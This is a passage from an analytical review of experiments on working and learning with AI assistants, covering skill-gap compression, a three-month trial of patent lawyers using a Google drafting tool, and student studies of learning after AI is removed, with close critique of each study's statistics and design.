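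The logic result may not hold for other questions of the same kind. The test had only 20 questions, and when Riedl and Weidmann treated them as a sample from a larger pool, the advantage over the better of human and AI had an uncertainty range of −2.1 to +9.9 points.

Riedl and Weidmann use this experiment as a negative control, a case where a sound method should not find the effect. The result shows that their method doesn't automatically find gains where the AI fails. It is weaker evidence that conversation made the difference, because "wrong" meant something different in each dataset. People in the advice experiment saw a wrong answer on the screen, while the AI in the chatbot experiment had failed a test with one-letter answers but may have given the person the right answer.

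### How much narrower is the gap?

Riedl and Weidmann report that AI compressed the skill gap by 59 per cent. That figure is the fall in the variance of ability, from 1.39 when people worked alone to 0.58 when they worked with AI. The standard deviation, which is the square root of the variance, fell from about 1.18 to 0.76, or 35 per cent, so the typical distance between two people shrank by about a third.

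Riedl and Weidmann acknowledge that some of the narrowing of the gap is a ceiling effect. Multiple-choice questions also give no extra credit for a better argument or a more original solution. The gap might narrow less, or not at all, on open-ended work where strong performers can keep improving.

The correlation between solo and collaborative ability was 0.34, with an uncertainty range of 0.15 to 0.54. People who performed best alone were more likely than others to do well with AI, but many people's rankings changed. If the 0.34 figure is right, solo ability accounts for only about 12 per cent (0.34 squared) of the variation in collaborative ability.

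The two abilities may be more closely related than that. Among people who had answered six questions alone rather than three, the correlation was 0.64, which would raise the shared variation to 41 per cent. Estimates of solo ability from two separate sets of solo questions had a correlation of 0.82. That correlation should be higher than the one between solo and assisted ability if the two abilities differ, and it is, but the margins of error overlap. The data support two partly separate abilities but don't show how separate they are.

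### Substitute for one skill, complement to another

An assistant substitutes for a skill if it makes the skill less valuable, and complements a skill if it makes the skill more valuable. The same assistant can do both when more than one skill is relevant, much as a calculator makes it less important to be good at mental arithmetic and more important to know which calculation to do.

Riedl and Weidmann tested this by isolating the part of collaborative ability that is unrelated to solo ability. They then measured how much each skill helped on questions that the AI found easy or hard, this time judging difficulty by the AI's free-text answers. One unit of solo ability was worth 1 unit when people worked alone but only 0.46 with AI, so AI roughly halved the value of solo ability.

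If two people differ by one unit in solo ability and the weaker has a 50 per cent chance of answering a question correctly alone, the stronger has a 73 per cent chance, a lead of 23 points. If AI raises the weaker person's chance to 75 per cent and solo ability keeps its full value, the stronger person's chance rises to 89 per cent. The lead falls to 14 points because both are closer to 100 per cent. If solo ability keeps only 0.46 of its value, the stronger person's chance rises to 83 per cent and the lead falls to 8 points. In this example, the percentage scale accounts for 9 of the 15 points by which the lead shrinks, and substitution accounts for the other 6.

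The separate collaborative skill gave people a larger advantage on questions the AI was good at, but solo ability did not. When a question was one SD easier for the AI, the advantage of someone one SD above average in collaborative skill grew by about 0.5 units with GPT-4o and 0.3 with Llama. This makes sense if part of the skill is getting the AI to do what it already can, for instance by stating the question completely. If the skill were only catching the AI's errors, it would help most where the AI was weak.

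The result suggests that AI may narrow the gap between workers when they are sorted by solo performance but widen it when they are sorted by skill at using AI. It doesn't explain why the better-performing Kenyan entrepreneurs gained more, since nobody measured their collaborative ability separately. Adding the interactions between skills and questions improved the model's predictions only modestly, and the uncertainty in that improvement was about as large as the improvement itself.

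### Inferring what the AI knows

Riedl and Weidmann studied what makes someone good at working with AI by having GPT-4.1 rate people's messages to a chatbot from 0 to 5 for signs of theory of mind. Messages scored higher if people explained what they already knew, supplied information the chatbot lacked or questioned a doubtful answer. Higher ratings were associated with better performance with AI, but had no clear relation to performance alone.

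Theory of mind ratings had a modest correlation of 0.22 with the part of collaborative ability that is unrelated to solo ability. The estimated difference between theory of mind's effect with AI and its effect without AI was 0.65, with an uncertainty range of 0.02 to 1.26. Under some reasonable statistical assumptions, the range included zero.

People also got better responses from the chatbot on questions where their messages showed more theory of mind than usual. A fixed trait such as general intelligence or experience with chatbots can't easily explain that. But the theory-of-mind rating partly measures how well someone wrote the message. GPT-4.1 rated the messages, and its instructions listed writing "answer this question" without including the question as a sign of poor theory of mind. Any chatbot will respond badly to such a message. GPT-4.1 also graded the quality of the responses,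 so its biases could have affected both ratings. Riedl and Weidmann say their design can't establish cause and effect. Teaching some randomly chosen people to consider what the AI knows would be a better test.

### Knowing one's own ability

A person who receives a suggestion also has to judge whether it is likely to be better than her own answer. Two people with the same solo ability can therefore gain different amounts from AI if they differ in calibration. Suppose both are right half the time on their own and the AI is right three quarters of the time. One knows this, follows the AI and gains 25 percentage points, while the other believes she is right nine times out of ten, ignores the AI and gains nothing.

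Caplin, Deming, Weidmann and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The ABC's of Who Benefits from Working with AI*. Their AI gave accurate information about its own reliability, so differences in how well people used it depended largely on their beliefs about their own ability. People with low ability gained more on average. Among people of equal ability, those with accurate beliefs gained more, and people who knew that their ability was low gained the most. The team calculated that if people assessed themselves accurately, AI would reduce inequality in performance nearly twice as much.

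That calculation assumes a change in beliefs that the experiment did not produce. Chatbots make the problem harder because they rarely give a reliable estimate of their own accuracy, so users have to judge the AI as well as themselves. The BCG consultants became more confident in GPT-4 without getting better at judging what it could do.

### AI interaction competence

Anand and Idan (2026), in *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide*, define "AI interaction competence" as the ability to write precise prompts, check the answers and refine them. They recruited 179 students at Texas A&M University, mostly engineers, to study how large language models work for at least three hours a day over three days. A randomly chosen group could use only the free version of ChatGPT, while the others could use anything except language models. The students then took a multiple-choice exam with one page of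 notes allowed.

The ChatGPT group scored 56 per cent on average and the other group 48 per cent. Neither students' grades nor their prior knowledge of the subject was clearly related to how much they gained from ChatGPT. Students with higher interaction competence gained more, and among beginners in particular, a large gain depended on being good at using AI.

This fits the idea of a separate collaborative ability, but it concerns what people learned from AI rather than the quality of work they produced with it. The evidence is also weak for two reasons:

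- Anand and Idan give conflicting accounts of how they measured competence. They list it among the things students rated themselves on before the study, but later write that they inferred it from behaviour and never asked students to assess it. Confidence and demonstrated skill are different things, so it is unclear which of them predicted the gains.
- Twenty students dropped out of the group without ChatGPT and only nine out of the group with it. If the least motivated students left the first group, its average would be too high and the benefit of ChatGPT would look too small. If its busiest and ablest students left, the bias would go the other way.

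Some of the beginners with ChatGPT also received an outline of which topics to study and in what order. They averaged 45 per cent, against 38 per cent for beginners without one, and their scores were less spread out. The outline seemed to help students with low competence most. Both results could be due to chance (p between 0.05 and 0.10). An extra hour of study a day made no difference, with an average of 37 per cent. If the outline result holds up, an organisation could help weak users of AI by structuring the task for them, without first making them experts at prompting.

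### Synergy across 74 studies

The hotel review and bird examples near the beginning came from the 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, which combined 370 results from 74 studies. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone. The pairs tended to do better than either alone, which is called synergy, when people were better than the AI, and to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. The results for GPT-4o and Llama roughly fit that pattern, since people improved on the weaker model's free-text score but not on the stronger one's. Showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation of its answer did not produce synergy overall.

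Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy*, argue that most of these experiments gave people little chance to learn when to trust the AI. The typical study had one session, about 30 tasks and no practice. Only 10 of the 74 studies had conditions where participants saw the right answer after each task. Without those answers, people can't learn which kinds of cases the AI gets wrong.

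Berger and colleagues reanalysed the results by whether people received such feedback. The table gives synergy in standard deviations, where a negative number means that people with AI did worse than the people alone or the AI alone, whichever was better.

| Conditions | Results | Synergy | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 272 | −0.17 | −0.37 to 0.00 |
| Feedback | 98 | +0.12 | −0.28 to +0.34 |
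| Explanations, no feedback | 148 | −0.31 | −0.48 to −0.11 |
| Explanations and feedback | 24 | +0.30 | −0.18 to +0.48 |

The only clear result in the table is that people using AI with explanations but no feedback did worse than whichever was better alone, the person or the AI. An explanation can make a wrong answer more convincing, and people who never learn the right answer have no reason to become more sceptical. With feedback, the estimates are positive, but the true effects could easily be zero. The difference between results with and without feedback was larger when people also saw explanations, at 0.60 SD, though its margin of error ran from 0 to 0.94.

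Researchers who provided feedback may also have chosen easier tasks, better AI systems or more motivated participants. Berger and colleagues adjusted for the study characteristics that Vaccaro and colleagues had recorded, and the direction of the results stayed the same, but unrecorded differences could remain. None of the 74 studies directly tested whether feedback helps people work with AI by randomly assigning who received it. Feedback is also harder to provide outside the laboratory, where a manager or a lawyer may not learn for months whether advice was right.

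## Patent lawyers over three months

A patent lawyer may wait years to learn whether an application was well written, because some weaknesses appear only when someone challenges the patent in court. Junior lawyers learn through years of supervised practice. An AI tool that writes their drafts might teach them faster, or it might take away the practice they need. In *Does AI Assistance Enhance or Erode Expertise?*, Autor, Rodchenko and colleagues (2026) gave practising patent lawyers such a tool for three months and then tested them without it. People had used AI for a few days at most in the other randomised trials described so far that ended with a test without it.

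Junior lawyers' drafts improved more with AI than senior lawyers' drafts did. When the lawyers worked without AI, only the seniors who had previously used it did better on average than colleagues who had not. David Autor, an economist at MIT, concludes that AI makes performance more equal but skill less equal. The trial measured what was needed to test that idea, but too few junior lawyers finished it to settle the question.

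### The lawyers and the tool

According to *Google과 NBER이 공개한 특허변호사 133명과 AI의 협업 실험 결과* (Park, 2026), a detailed Korean summary of the paper, the researchers invited 24 American law firms that regularly draft patents for Google, and 11 took part. The firms nominated 156 lawyers, and 133 completed the introductory steps. The researchers randomly gave 90 of them the AI tool and put the other 43 in a control group, balancing the groups by experience within each firm. Both groups earned their contracted hourly rate for time spent on the tests.

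Autor (2025), in *AI & Expertise research with patent lawyers*, registered the plan before the trial and attributed the choice to make the AI group twice as large to recruitment constraints and Google's goals for acquiring users. This split makes the comparison slightly less precise than equal groups of the same total size would.

The tool, InFlow, was an unreleased writing assistant from Google Labs. It could rewrite a selected passage, add text at a chosen point and comment on a draft as an editor, expert or reader would. It could also search a document for inconsistencies using rules the lawyer set. The AI group also received a library of prompts for patent drafting. The control group used its existing legal software and got access to InFlow after the trial.

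### Drafting with AI, correcting without it

The most important part of a patent is its claims, the sentences that define what it protects. In the drafting tests, lawyers received an inventor's notes and drawings for a fictional invention. They had to write a description of the invention and five to seven dependent claims, which add detail to a main claim. The final test was redlining, or marking corrections and comments on someone else's document. The table shows how many lawyers completed each test.

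| Test | Who could use AI | Control group | AI group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting after 10 days | AI group only | 35 | 70 |
| Drafting after 90 days | AI group only | 31 | 67 |
| Redlining after 90 days | Nobody | 29 | 62 |

The drafting tests measure assisted performance. In the redlining test, all the lawyers received the same patent draft, full of substantive and stylistic errors. They had to correct five parts of it, including the claims, and list five to ten strengths and vulnerabilities. Nobody had a tool to suggest what was wrong, so the score depended on what each lawyer noticed and how well she fixed it.

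Autor and colleagues treat this as a measure of judgement because it resembles the way senior lawyers review drafts. Park cites "patent profanity", the profession's name for wording that can ruin a patent. If a claim calls a part "essential", a competitor may be able to avoid the patent by leaving that part out. Such a sentence can be clear and grammatical, so a reviewer needs to know how the wording would affect a dispute. Lawyers also need this skill when they use AI, because they remain responsible for what they file. Nordqvist (2026), in *AI improved patent drafts, but lasting skill gains depended on experience*, points out that the US patent office expects them to check the accuracy of AI-assisted submissions.

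Six attorneys from a separate law firm graded the work without knowing who had used AI. Two of them, chosen at random, scored each submission from 1 to 5 on five criteria:

- **Enforceability:** whether the patent would hold up in court.
- **Technical accuracy:** whether it described the invention correctly.
- **Strategic ambiguity:** whether the claims were as broad and flexible as the patent office's rules allow.
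- **Completeness:** whether anything was missing or inconsistent.
- **Clarity:** whether it was easy to understand.

Many of the experiments on writing and business problems rewarded fluent prose, but these criteria give more weight to whether a document would serve its legal purpose.

### Better drafts, but uneven learning

The AI group's drafts scored 0.34 SD higher than the control group's after 10 days and 0.38 SD higher after 90 days. Park reports that a gain of 0.34 SD corresponds to a rise of about 10 percentile points among lawyers without AI. Juniors (lawyers with less than seven years in practice) gained more than seniors, so AI narrowed the gap in draft quality between the two groups.

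The advantage from AI hardly grew between the two tests, although the lawyers had almost three more months to learn to use the tool. There is little sign, then, that they got better at working with AI through practice. But the later task was harder and the tool had changed, so the two gains aren't strictly comparable.

On the redlining test, seniors who had used AI scored 0.45 SD higher than seniors who had not. Juniors who had used it did no better on average than other juniors. Google Research's *Does better work always mean better workers?*, a summary by Autor and Tanya Rodchenko, adds that the juniors who had used AI had more strong scores and more low ones than the control group.

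The estimated carry-over was therefore positive for seniors and about zero for juniors. As with the consultants who attempted data science, the juniors may still have learned something, because the control group was practising too. The trial found no sign that AI had eroded the juniors' judgement on average, although the wider spread could mean that it helped some and harmed others.

### Does learning from AI require expertise?

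In Lichtenberg's *The economist behind the ‘China shock’ says AI is a paradoxical ‘skill-disequalizer’* (2026), Autor describes AI as "a performance equalizer, but a skill-disequalizer". AI can narrow the gap in assisted performance while the gap in unassisted performance widens. Suppose a senior would score 60 without AI and a junior 50. If AI raises their scores to 62 and 58, the gap shrinks from 10 points to 4. If the senior later scores 65 without AI and the junior still scores 50, the unassisted gap grows from 10 points to 15. A firm that looked only at assisted drafts would think the junior was catching up.

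Autor's explanation is that only lawyers who already had "foundational mental models" could use AI to improve their skills. A mental model is an understanding of how the parts of a patent work together, such as how one word in a claim changes what a competitor may sell. A lawyer with this understanding can ask why the AI suggested a phrase, recognise a bad suggestion and remember a good one, while a lawyer without it may accept a phrase because it sounds professional, and learn little. Autor warns young professionals about an "illusion of competence", which could arise if they mistook the quality of their AI-assisted work for their own ability.

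This is plausible, but the trial compared lawyers by years in practice and did not vary their understanding. Any of several other differences between senior and junior lawyers could explain why seniors gained more. Seniors probably review more drafts, so the redlining test was closer to their everyday work. They may also find it easier to overrule a tool, or they may use it to criticise their own writing while juniors use it to produce text.

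Evidence from other settings doesn't clearly support a need for prior expertise. Support agents who had followed an AI tool's suggestions closely stayed faster during outages, but the researchers did not separate weak agents from strong ones. The American Arbitration Association's *Can AI Make Lawyers Better?* reports that law students who used AI early in an assignment did better later without it, even though they had not yet begun to practise.

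### Seven junior lawyers without AI

Of the 133 lawyers who started, 91 completed the redlining test. Completion rates were similar, at 67 per cent in the control group and 69 per cent in the AI group, though dropout could still have biased the comparison. Only 24 of those who finished were juniors, so the result for juniors comes from comparing 17 people in the AI group with 7 in the control group.

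The table gives rough margins of error for a simple comparison of averages. They assume that scores in each group were about as spread out as in the whole control group.

| Lawyers | Control group | AI group | Effect of earlier AI access | Rough margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seniors | 22 | 45 | +0.45 SD | ±0.5 SD |
| Juniors | 7 | 17 | No average gain | ±0.9 SD |

By this rough calculation, juniors could have gained or lost as much as seniors apparently gained. Even the seniors' gain is uncertain. To show that AI makes skill less equal, the trial would have to show that seniors gained more than juniors. The estimated difference is about 0.45 SD, with a margin of error of about 1 SD. Adjusting for differences between firms and graders can make estimates more precise, but it would have to cut this margin by more than half to make chance an unlikely explanation.

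Seven people are also too few to show how much juniors' scores normally vary. With groups of 7 and 17, a standard test would detect a wider spread in the AI group only if its SD were more than twice the control group's. One or two unusual lawyers in the control group could make the AI group's spread look unusually wide or normal.

The definition of a junior may also matter. The researchers balanced the groups around the median experience in each firm but compared results using a cut-off of seven years, an industry convention recommended by Google's own lawyers. The sample is so small that moving a few people across that line could change the result. Regression to the mean is not a problem here, just as it is not in the comparison of junior and senior staff at Microsoft.

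Graders agreed only moderately, which adds to the uncertainty. The correlation between two graders' scores was between 0.47 and 0.59, slightly better than in Noy and Zhang's writing experiment. At a correlation of 0.5, the average of two grades has a reliability of about 0.67. Random disagreement doesn't favour either group, but it makes real differences harder to detect.

The researchers also had Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model, grade every submission, but used its scores only as supplementary evidence. That caution is justified, since *Vibe Patenting* (Vinokur, 2026) found that how well an AI judge of patent drafts agreed with a professional patent attorney depended strongly on the criterion.

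### What else could explain the seniors' gain

Even if the seniors' gain is real, it may not reflect better general legal judgement. The flawed draft was written by AI, and lawyers who had spent three months reading and correcting AI text might have learned its typical mistakes. Knowing those mistakes would help them less with a draft by a human colleague. That would still be a useful skill in a firm that uses AI, but a narrower one than Autor and colleagues describe.

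Time is another possible explanation. At 90 days, lawyers had four hours in total for drafting and redlining. If the tool helped the AI group finish drafting sooner, its members had more time and energy for redlining, and their redlining results would partly reflect the assistance that the test was meant to exclude. This applies to juniors too, so it can't by itself explain why only seniors gained.

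The trial also has no test in which everyone drafts a patent without AI. The tool did the drafting for the lawyers, so drafting is the skill they were most likely to lose through lack of practice. A junior might have become better or worse at writing a draft from scratch while still correcting other people's drafts as well as before.

The public registration leaves some doubt about whether the researchers fully planned the main comparison in advance. Autor wrote that lawyers would draft patents and redline existing drafts in both rounds, and that the AI group would have the tool for experimental tasks. The registration doesn't clearly describe a final test that anyone would take without AI. A redlining test in the first round, before lawyers had used the tool for long, would have helped show how much each group improved.

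### Google's part and a changing tool

Lichtenberg reports that Google supplied the tool, ran the study, paid its direct costs and employs Autor's six co-authors. Autor is a visiting fellow at the company, and MIT's committee on research with human subjects determined that MIT was not engaged in the research. The participating firms also work for Google, so their lawyers had a reason to take its tool seriously and perhaps to try harder with it.

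Outside attorneys graded the work without knowing who had used AI, which limits the influence of these interests on the scores. The study also found that juniors gained no skill on average, a result that a company selling AI tools wouldn't obviously want. But Google also influenced choices that blind grading can't correct, such as the criteria and the definition of a senior lawyer.

Google updated InFlow several times between May 2025 and February 2026, including a change of the default chat model to Gemini 2.5 Pro. Lawyers who started at different times used somewhat different tools, so the results don't describe any single version. Newer models have also come out since then. Law360's *Tech In-House Attys Say AI Rivals Humans At Writing Patents* reports that current and former Google and Meta lawyers said at an October 2026 conference that experienced attorneys often prefer AI-written patents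 to human ones in blind tests. If AI alone can now draft that well, the gap between juniors' and seniors' assisted drafts may shrink further, because both can hand in much the same text. The lawyer's remaining contribution would then be the kind of checking that the redlining test measures.

### What a larger trial must add

A larger trial would above all need more junior lawyers. If AI raises seniors' skill by 0.45 SD more than juniors', a simple comparison would need about 155 people in each of four groups (juniors and seniors, with and without AI) to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that difference. About 620 lawyers would have to finish, so the trial would have to start with about 900 if a third drop out again. Autor had planned for at most 350 participants. Even if all of them had finished and half had been juniors, the trial would have had only about a 50 per cent chance of detecting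 such a difference.

Better measurement would reduce the number of lawyers needed. If every lawyer took a redlining test before getting the tool, and scores on that test correlated at 0.7 with the final ones, about half as many lawyers would be enough. If all six graders scored each submission, the reliability of the average grade would rise from about 0.67 to 0.86.

To find out what people learn, researchers would also have to test drafting without AI, give redlining its own time limit and include flawed drafts written by people. To test Autor's explanation, they would need to measure legal understanding at the start and compare juniors who already have a good mental model with juniors who don't. If he is right, the first group should learn more from AI, even when both groups have spent the same number of years in practice. Another test a year or more later would show whether the seniors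 keep their advantage and whether the juniors, who have most of their training ahead of them, begin to gain or fall behind.

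## Students and doctors tested after the assistant is removed

Too few junior lawyers finished the patent trial to show what beginners learn from an AI assistant. Experiments with students are larger, but their results conflict. Pupils who practised maths with an open chatbot scored lower in an exam minutes later, though this loss is less certain than most reports suggest. Adults who had a chatbot for fraction problems solved fewer of them after losing it, and some gave up sooner. But undergraduates who could use ChatGPT to study a new topic learned more than those who could not, and probably still knew more a week later. The two main studies of doctors, both on colonoscopy, also have conflicting results.

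### Maths practice with an open chatbot and a guided tutor

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani et al., 2024) describes a trial of two chatbots with nearly 1,000 pupils at a large Turkish high school in autumn 2023. In each of four 90-minute sessions, a teacher reviewed a topic, and pupils practised it and then took an exam without books or laptops. Each exam problem closely resembled a practice problem, and both the practice and the exam counted towards grades.

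During practice, some classes had only their notes and textbook. Others had an open chatbot that ran on GPT-4 and worked much like ChatGPT. The rest had a guided tutor built on the same model and instructed to give hints without revealing the answer. Teachers had also supplied this tutor with correct solutions and common mistakes. The table shows average scores out of 100, calculated by adding the estimated effects to the control group's average.

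| Help during practice | Practice score | Exam score without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Notes and textbook | 28 | 32 |
| Open chatbot | 42 (48% higher) | 27 (17% lower) |
| Guided tutor | 65 (127% higher) | 32 (1% lower) |

*Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, an earlier version of the paper, reports that the open chatbot gave the correct answer only 51 per cent of the time when asked for one. The researchers think that pupils did worse in the exam mainly because they had relied too heavily on the chatbot, and less because its mistakes had misled them. Their estimates support this only weakly. For exam problems whose practice version the chatbot always solved correctly, the estimated loss was 3.5 points, compared with 5.4 overall, but the 3.5-point loss could be due to chance. Since the guided tutor had both correct solutions and instructions to give hints, the experiment can't show which of these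 protected pupils.

Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that the exam loss could be due to chance (p = 0.11). The 2,848 exam results came from only 44 classes. Pupils in the same class share a teacher and much else, so their results provide less information than those of unrelated pupils. Only 13 classes had the open chatbot, and six of those had teachers who taught no class with a different kind of practice. After a correction for the small number of classes, the margin of error runs from a 39 per cent loss to a 5 per cent gain for the open chatbot, and from a 13 per cent loss to a 10 per cent gain for the guided tutor. The practice gains from both chatbots remain clear.

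The pupils with the open chatbot didn't realise they had learned less than others, and those with the guided tutor wrongly thought they had done better in the exam.

Both chatbots made practice scores more equal but had no clear effect on inequality in the exam. Bastani and colleagues link the practice result to earlier findings that AI helps the weakest most. But they measured inequality with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, which sums the squares of each pupil's share of all the points and falls even when every pupil gains the same number of points. If two pupils go from 20 and 40 points to 50 and 70, the index falls although the gap is still 20 points. The drop in measured inequality may therefore only reflect higher scores for everyone. The team also compared the effects on different kinds of pupils, as planned, and found little or no evidence that they differed.

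### Solving fewer problems and skipping more

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, by Liu, Christian and colleagues, reports three experiments with 1,222 American adults recruited online. Two used fraction problems and one used reading questions from practice material for the SAT, a college admission test. A randomly chosen group had GPT-5 in a sidebar during practice. In the fraction experiments, the chatbot already had each problem and its solution, so a person could type "answer?" and copy the reply. The researchers then removed the AI without warning, and everyone was given three more problems to do alone.

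| Experiment | People analysed | Solved, never had AI | Solved, had AI earlier | Skipped, never had AI | Skipped, had AI earlier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first | 305 | 74% | 57% | 11% | 20% |
| Fractions, repeated | 585 | 77% | 71% | 7% | 10% |
| Reading | 168 | 89% | 76% | 1% | 8% |

The first experiment had a serious flaw. The researchers excluded people who solved fewer than three practice problems, but people in the AI group who were bad at fractions could pass by copying from the AI. As a result, 97 per cent of the AI group stayed in the analysis, but only 74 per cent of the control group did. If 97 per cent of the control group had stayed too, and the 38 extra people had solved none of the final problems, the control group's solve rate would have been 56 per cent, about the same as the AI group's. Assuming they would have solved none is extreme, but people who can't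 solve three easy problems would probably have done badly on harder ones.

The repeat experiment is more reliable. Everyone first did three easy problems without AI, and the researchers decided whom to exclude using only those problems and an attention check. They also gave the control group a sidebar and later removed it, so both groups saw the screen change. The loss was 6 percentage points (0.20 SD), down from 17 in the first experiment, and was still statistically significant (p = 0.019).

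Liu and colleagues measured persistence by how often people pressed a button to skip a problem. Wrong answers carried no penalty, so anyone who skipped had chosen not to try. But everyone received the same payment however they answered, and skipping let them finish sooner. The measure therefore shows how much effort people make without a reward, and they might behave differently in an exam that matters. In the repeat experiment, the difference in skipping could be due to chance (p = 0.24).

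Giving up can explain only part of the lower solve rates. The people who had used AI skipped 9, 3 and 7 percentage points more problems in the three experiments, and solved 17, 6 and 13 points fewer. Even if they would have solved every extra problem they skipped, that would account for only about half of each gap, so they must also have given more wrong answers.

In the repeat experiment, 61 per cent of the AI group said they had mainly used the chatbot to get answers. They later solved 65 per cent of the problems and skipped 13 per cent. Those who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76 per cent and skipped 5 per cent, much like the control group. But people chose how to use the chatbot, so those who asked for hints may have done better because they were already more able or more motivated. The 12 per cent who said they hadn't used the chatbot solved 89 per cent of the problems,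 compared with 77 per cent for the control group, although both had practised without AI. Those non-users were probably better at fractions or more motivated from the start, a difference that the three easy problems at the beginning had not revealed.

### Undergraduates who knew more a week later

*Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026) found a benefit from unrestricted AI. In spring 2025, 211 undergraduates at Middlebury College had up to 35 minutes to learn about blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing and write an essay on the topic. A randomly chosen group could use any AI tool, and about 70 per cent did, nearly always ChatGPT. The other students could use the web and the college library. Everyone then took a short test without help, and about a week later took a longer test and wrote another essay, again without AI.

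| Test without AI | Control group's score | Effect of earlier AI access | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same session | 56.3% | +7.2 points (0.28 SD) | 0.021 |
| A week later | 50.0% | +3.9 points (0.21 SD) | 0.068 |

The later gain is the better measure of learning, though the evidence for it is weaker. Students with AI access were more likely to break the rules during the first test, and Contractor and Reyes estimate that this could account for about a fifth of the first gain. They found no rule-breaking in the second session. Nobody had told the students there would be more tests, and only 5 per cent had looked up anything about their topic in between. Students who had earlier had AI access also wrote better second essays, by 0.24 SD, but this too could be chance (p = 0.083).

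Scores rose mainly in the middle of the range, with little change at the top or bottom. This doesn't show who benefited most, because it describes scores after AI access without sorting students by what they knew before. Students without AI access guessed that it would have raised their second-test score by 25.5 points, more than six times the measured gain.

Contractor and Reyes read the ChatGPT conversations and found that 61 per cent of users had only worked with the AI, for instance by asking it to explain concepts. Another 27 per cent had also let it do some of the work, and the rest mostly had it do the work for them. This last group's first essays scored 1.50 SD above the control group's, but the essays they wrote alone a week later scored 0.14 SD below. The group probably had fewer than ten students, and they had chosen to delegate, so the drop only suggests that delegating prevents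 learning.

### Why the effects differ

The table compares the carry-over from these experiments, using each study's own SD.

| People and practice | When the test came | Reward for test score | Carry-over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turkish pupils, open chatbot | Minutes later | School grade | −0.20 SD |
| Turkish pupils, guided tutor | Minutes later | School grade | −0.02 SD |
| Adults, fractions (repeat experiment) | Immediately | None | −0.20 SD |
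| Adults, reading | Immediately | None | −0.42 SD |
| Undergraduates, new topic | Minutes later | Lottery tickets | +0.28 SD |
| Undergraduates, new topic | A week later | Lottery tickets | +0.21 SD |

The timing of the test can't explain why the undergraduates gained, since they were already ahead in the first session. Rewarding good test scores isn't enough to protect learning either, because the Turkish pupils were working for a grade. Rewards may still matter if they encourage students to let the assistant do the work. The Turkish pupils' practice answers also counted towards their grades, which gave them a reason to copy. The undergraduates had some reason to delegate too, because they earned lottery tickets for their essays as well as their test answers.

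A more likely explanation is what the AI replaced. People learn fractions by solving problems, and a chatbot that supplies answers takes away that practice. The undergraduates mostly had to understand and remember facts. Both groups studied for about as long, but those with AI spent slightly less of their time writing and more of it reading and searching. In Schwarcz's trial, law students who used AI early in an assignment later did better without it. That result would fit this explanation if the AI helped them understand the material first.

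Contractor and Reyes collected six experiments that provide better evidence on answers and explanations. In each, everyone used the same AI tool, and the researchers randomly steered some people towards learning from it, for instance with a tutor that withheld answers or a requirement to take notes. Later test scores improved in four of the six, by 0.13 to 0.78 SD. The Turkish experiment is among the four, but in the reanalysis the difference between its two chatbots could be due to chance (p = 0.14). One of the two exceptions compared ordinary ChatGPT with a tutor that guided students step by step, and found no clear difference in learning. Guidance generally seems to help, but some versions do little.

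An explanation from an AI can have an effect that lasts for months. Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues reanalysed an experiment by Corbett and Tangen with 375 people who held a false belief about psychology. Some discussed it with an AI that tried to correct it, some read a textbook passage, and others talked to an AI about a neutral topic. On a 100-point scale, belief was 37 points lower after the corrective conversation than after the neutral one, and still 21 points lower two months later. More than half of the drop from 37 to 21 points came from the neutral group, whose belief also weakened. Regression to the mean may have contributed to that weakening, since the researchers had picked the false belief each person held most strongly. The corrective conversation lowered belief by only 8 to 13 points more than the textbook passage, so most of its benefit didn't require AI.

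### Homework over months and years

*The Generative AI Learning Penalty* (Strömberg, Lei and Wu, 2026) examines what happens when pupils use AI for homework over a long period, which short experiments can't show. It uses up to 30 months of school records for 26,811 pupils in grades 7 to 12 in a county in central China. In June 2025, the pupils reported when they had first used generative AI. The researchers compared score changes among pupils who had started using it with score changes among those who never had, much as Brynjolfsson and colleagues had done with support agents.

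After six months of AI use, homework scores were 18 per cent higher and the average assignment took 45 minutes instead of 64. Scores in monthly exams taken without AI fell by 20 per cent. Entrance exam scores fell by 24 per cent for high school and 18 per cent for college, though the full loss took about two years to appear.

The loss in monthly exams was 1.4 standard deviations (SD), about seven times the 0.2 SD loss in Turkey, although the percentage losses were similar, at 20 and 17 per cent. The Turkish exam had a low average and widely spread scores, so 17 per cent of the average was a small part of the spread. The Chinese pupils' scores are also less spread out because they are averaged over seven to nine subjects. Strömberg and colleagues estimate that the loss would be about half as large in the SDs of a single subject. A loss of 0.7 SD would still move an average pupil below about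 three quarters of the others.

Pupils chose whether and when to start using AI, which weakens the evidence for an effect this large. A teenager losing interest in school might both start using AI and get worse marks. The two-year estimates depend on pupils who started by mid-2023, when very few used AI, and these early users may have been unusual. About 81 per cent of AI users finished their homework faster than even the fastest non-users, which suggests they had the AI do it. AI users who spent as long on homework as non-users lost little. This fits the idea that AI harms learning when it replaces study time, but these pupils may simply have been more diligent.

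High-achieving pupils' scores fell more than others'. This may mean that AI narrowed the gap in unassisted performance by making the best pupils worse, or it may only reflect that pupils already near the bottom could not fall much further.

In *Faster Completion, Less Learning*, Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues (2026) used records from ALEKS, an American maths learning platform. They compared word problems, which a student can paste into a chatbot, with graph problems that require work on the screen, so they didn't have to compare users with non-users. In the eleven quarters after ChatGPT's release, the time spent learning word problems fell relative to graph problems by 27 per cent among college students and 31 per cent among high-school students. It hardly changed among pupils in grade 5.

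In supervised placement tests, on questions the platform chose at random, students' odds of answering a word problem correctly fell by 25 per cent relative to graph problems, with a margin of error from 2 to 44 per cent. A fall of 25 per cent in the odds would lower a student's chance of a correct answer from 70 per cent to about 64 per cent. In unsupervised tests, the odds rose by 85 per cent.

Rismanchian and colleagues argue that only AI use can easily explain both changes. The rise in unsupervised scores is good evidence that students used AI during those tests, but it doesn't show why supervised scores fell. If students had become worse readers for some other reason, they would also have found supervised word problems harder. The study is therefore stronger evidence that students changed how they do their work than that they learned less.

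### Doctors looking for growths in the bowel

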